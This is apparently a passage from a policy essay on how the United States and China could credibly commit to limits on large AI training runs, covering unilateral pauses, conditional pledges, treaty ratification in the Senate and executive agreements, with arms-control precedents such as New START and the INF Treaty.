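A unilateral pause is the most convincing signal a country could send, but also the most dangerous. It makes sense when the rival wants mutual restraint but doubts that the other side does. A time limit would reduce the risk. The United States could stop its largest training runs for three months, say what it expected from China in that time, and resume if China didn't do it. But a pause that short might not persuade China, since a company can spend three months preparing its next run.

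In a conditional pledge, a government promises to stay below a compute threshold as long as its rival does. The government gives up nothing if the rival refuses, so the rival may not believe the pledge. Putin's 2025 offer to keep observing the New START limits was open to the same doubt because it included no verification. The United States could make its pledge more credible by first inviting a joint team into one of its own data centres. The visit would reveal some secrets, but far fewer than a full inspection system would.

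Delaying a treaty's entry into force until both countries ratify it protects the one that ratifies first, but the other may wait, as China has done with the nuclear test ban. Negotiators could set a deadline, so that the first country's ratification would lapse if the other had not ratified within, for example, two years. A country that waited past the deadline would then lose the option of an agreement.

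The United States and Russia entered New START simultaneously. The US Senate approved the treaty in December 2010 and the Russian parliament in January 2011, but it took effect only when the two governments exchanged ratification documents on 5 February, so it never bound the United States alone. Simultaneous entry is the safest method for two rivals that have already decided they want an agreement, but it does little to persuade a rival that hasn't.

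A pause would also mean different things depending on which country made it. The United States would be putting its lead at risk, so China would have good reason to take an American pause seriously. If China stopped its largest training runs and let inspectors confirm it, American officials' frequent argument that the United States can't slow down because China won't would lose much of its force. An American government that kept racing after that would show that it wanted superiority. But China would be freezing its position behind the leader, so it has less reason than the United States to go first unless it expects something in return.

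### Winning ratification in Washington

A Chinese government that wanted a treaty could expect its legislature to approve it. An American president would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 voted. If the president's party held 50 seats and voted together, the president would still need 17 votes from other senators. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, when the treaty failed to win even a simple majority.

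*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) found that dovish leaders have to concede more than hawkish ones to win ratification. People expect a dove to favour arms control whatever the terms, so a dove's support is weak evidence that a treaty is safe. Doves therefore need the endorsement of hawks, who can ask for something in return. President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking votes for New START, which passed by 71 votes to 26. President Carter approved the MX missile shortly before he signed SALT II, but the Senate never voted on that treaty. Under the more hawkish Presidents Nixon and Reagan, the ABM Treaty passed by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5.

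There are few such treaties, and they differed in more than the President's reputation, so the examples can only illustrate the finding. If it holds for AI, a president known for toughness towards China could get a compute limit through the Senate more easily than a known supporter of disarmament. That matters only if the president wants a limit, and Trump has so far opposed international rules on AI.

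Concessions the President makes to win Senate votes for a treaty can also affect China's incentives. Senators might demand stricter chip controls, more money for military AI or a reserve of chips to restart training quickly if China cheated. A reserve could make the threat of retaliation more believable. But China might see any of these concessions as preparation for a race, which could make it less likely to ratify the treaty.

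A president could avoid the two-thirds vote with an executive agreement. Congress can authorise one by a simple majority in each house, as it did in 1972 for the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles. The President can make some agreements alone, but a US arms control law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any obligation to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Lawyers would probably disagree about whether that law covers a cap on commercial training runs. The government would also need legal authority to make private companies obey the cap, which it might have to get from Congress anyway.

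An executive agreement would be quicker than a treaty, but China might doubt that it would outlast the president who made it. The United States left the 2015 Iran agreement, which the Senate had never approved as a treaty, after a change of president. Senate approval also offers limited protection, since presidents withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties even though the Senate had approved both. An act of Congress that wrote the limit into domestic law might reassure China more than either form of agreement, because a president can't repeal a law alone.
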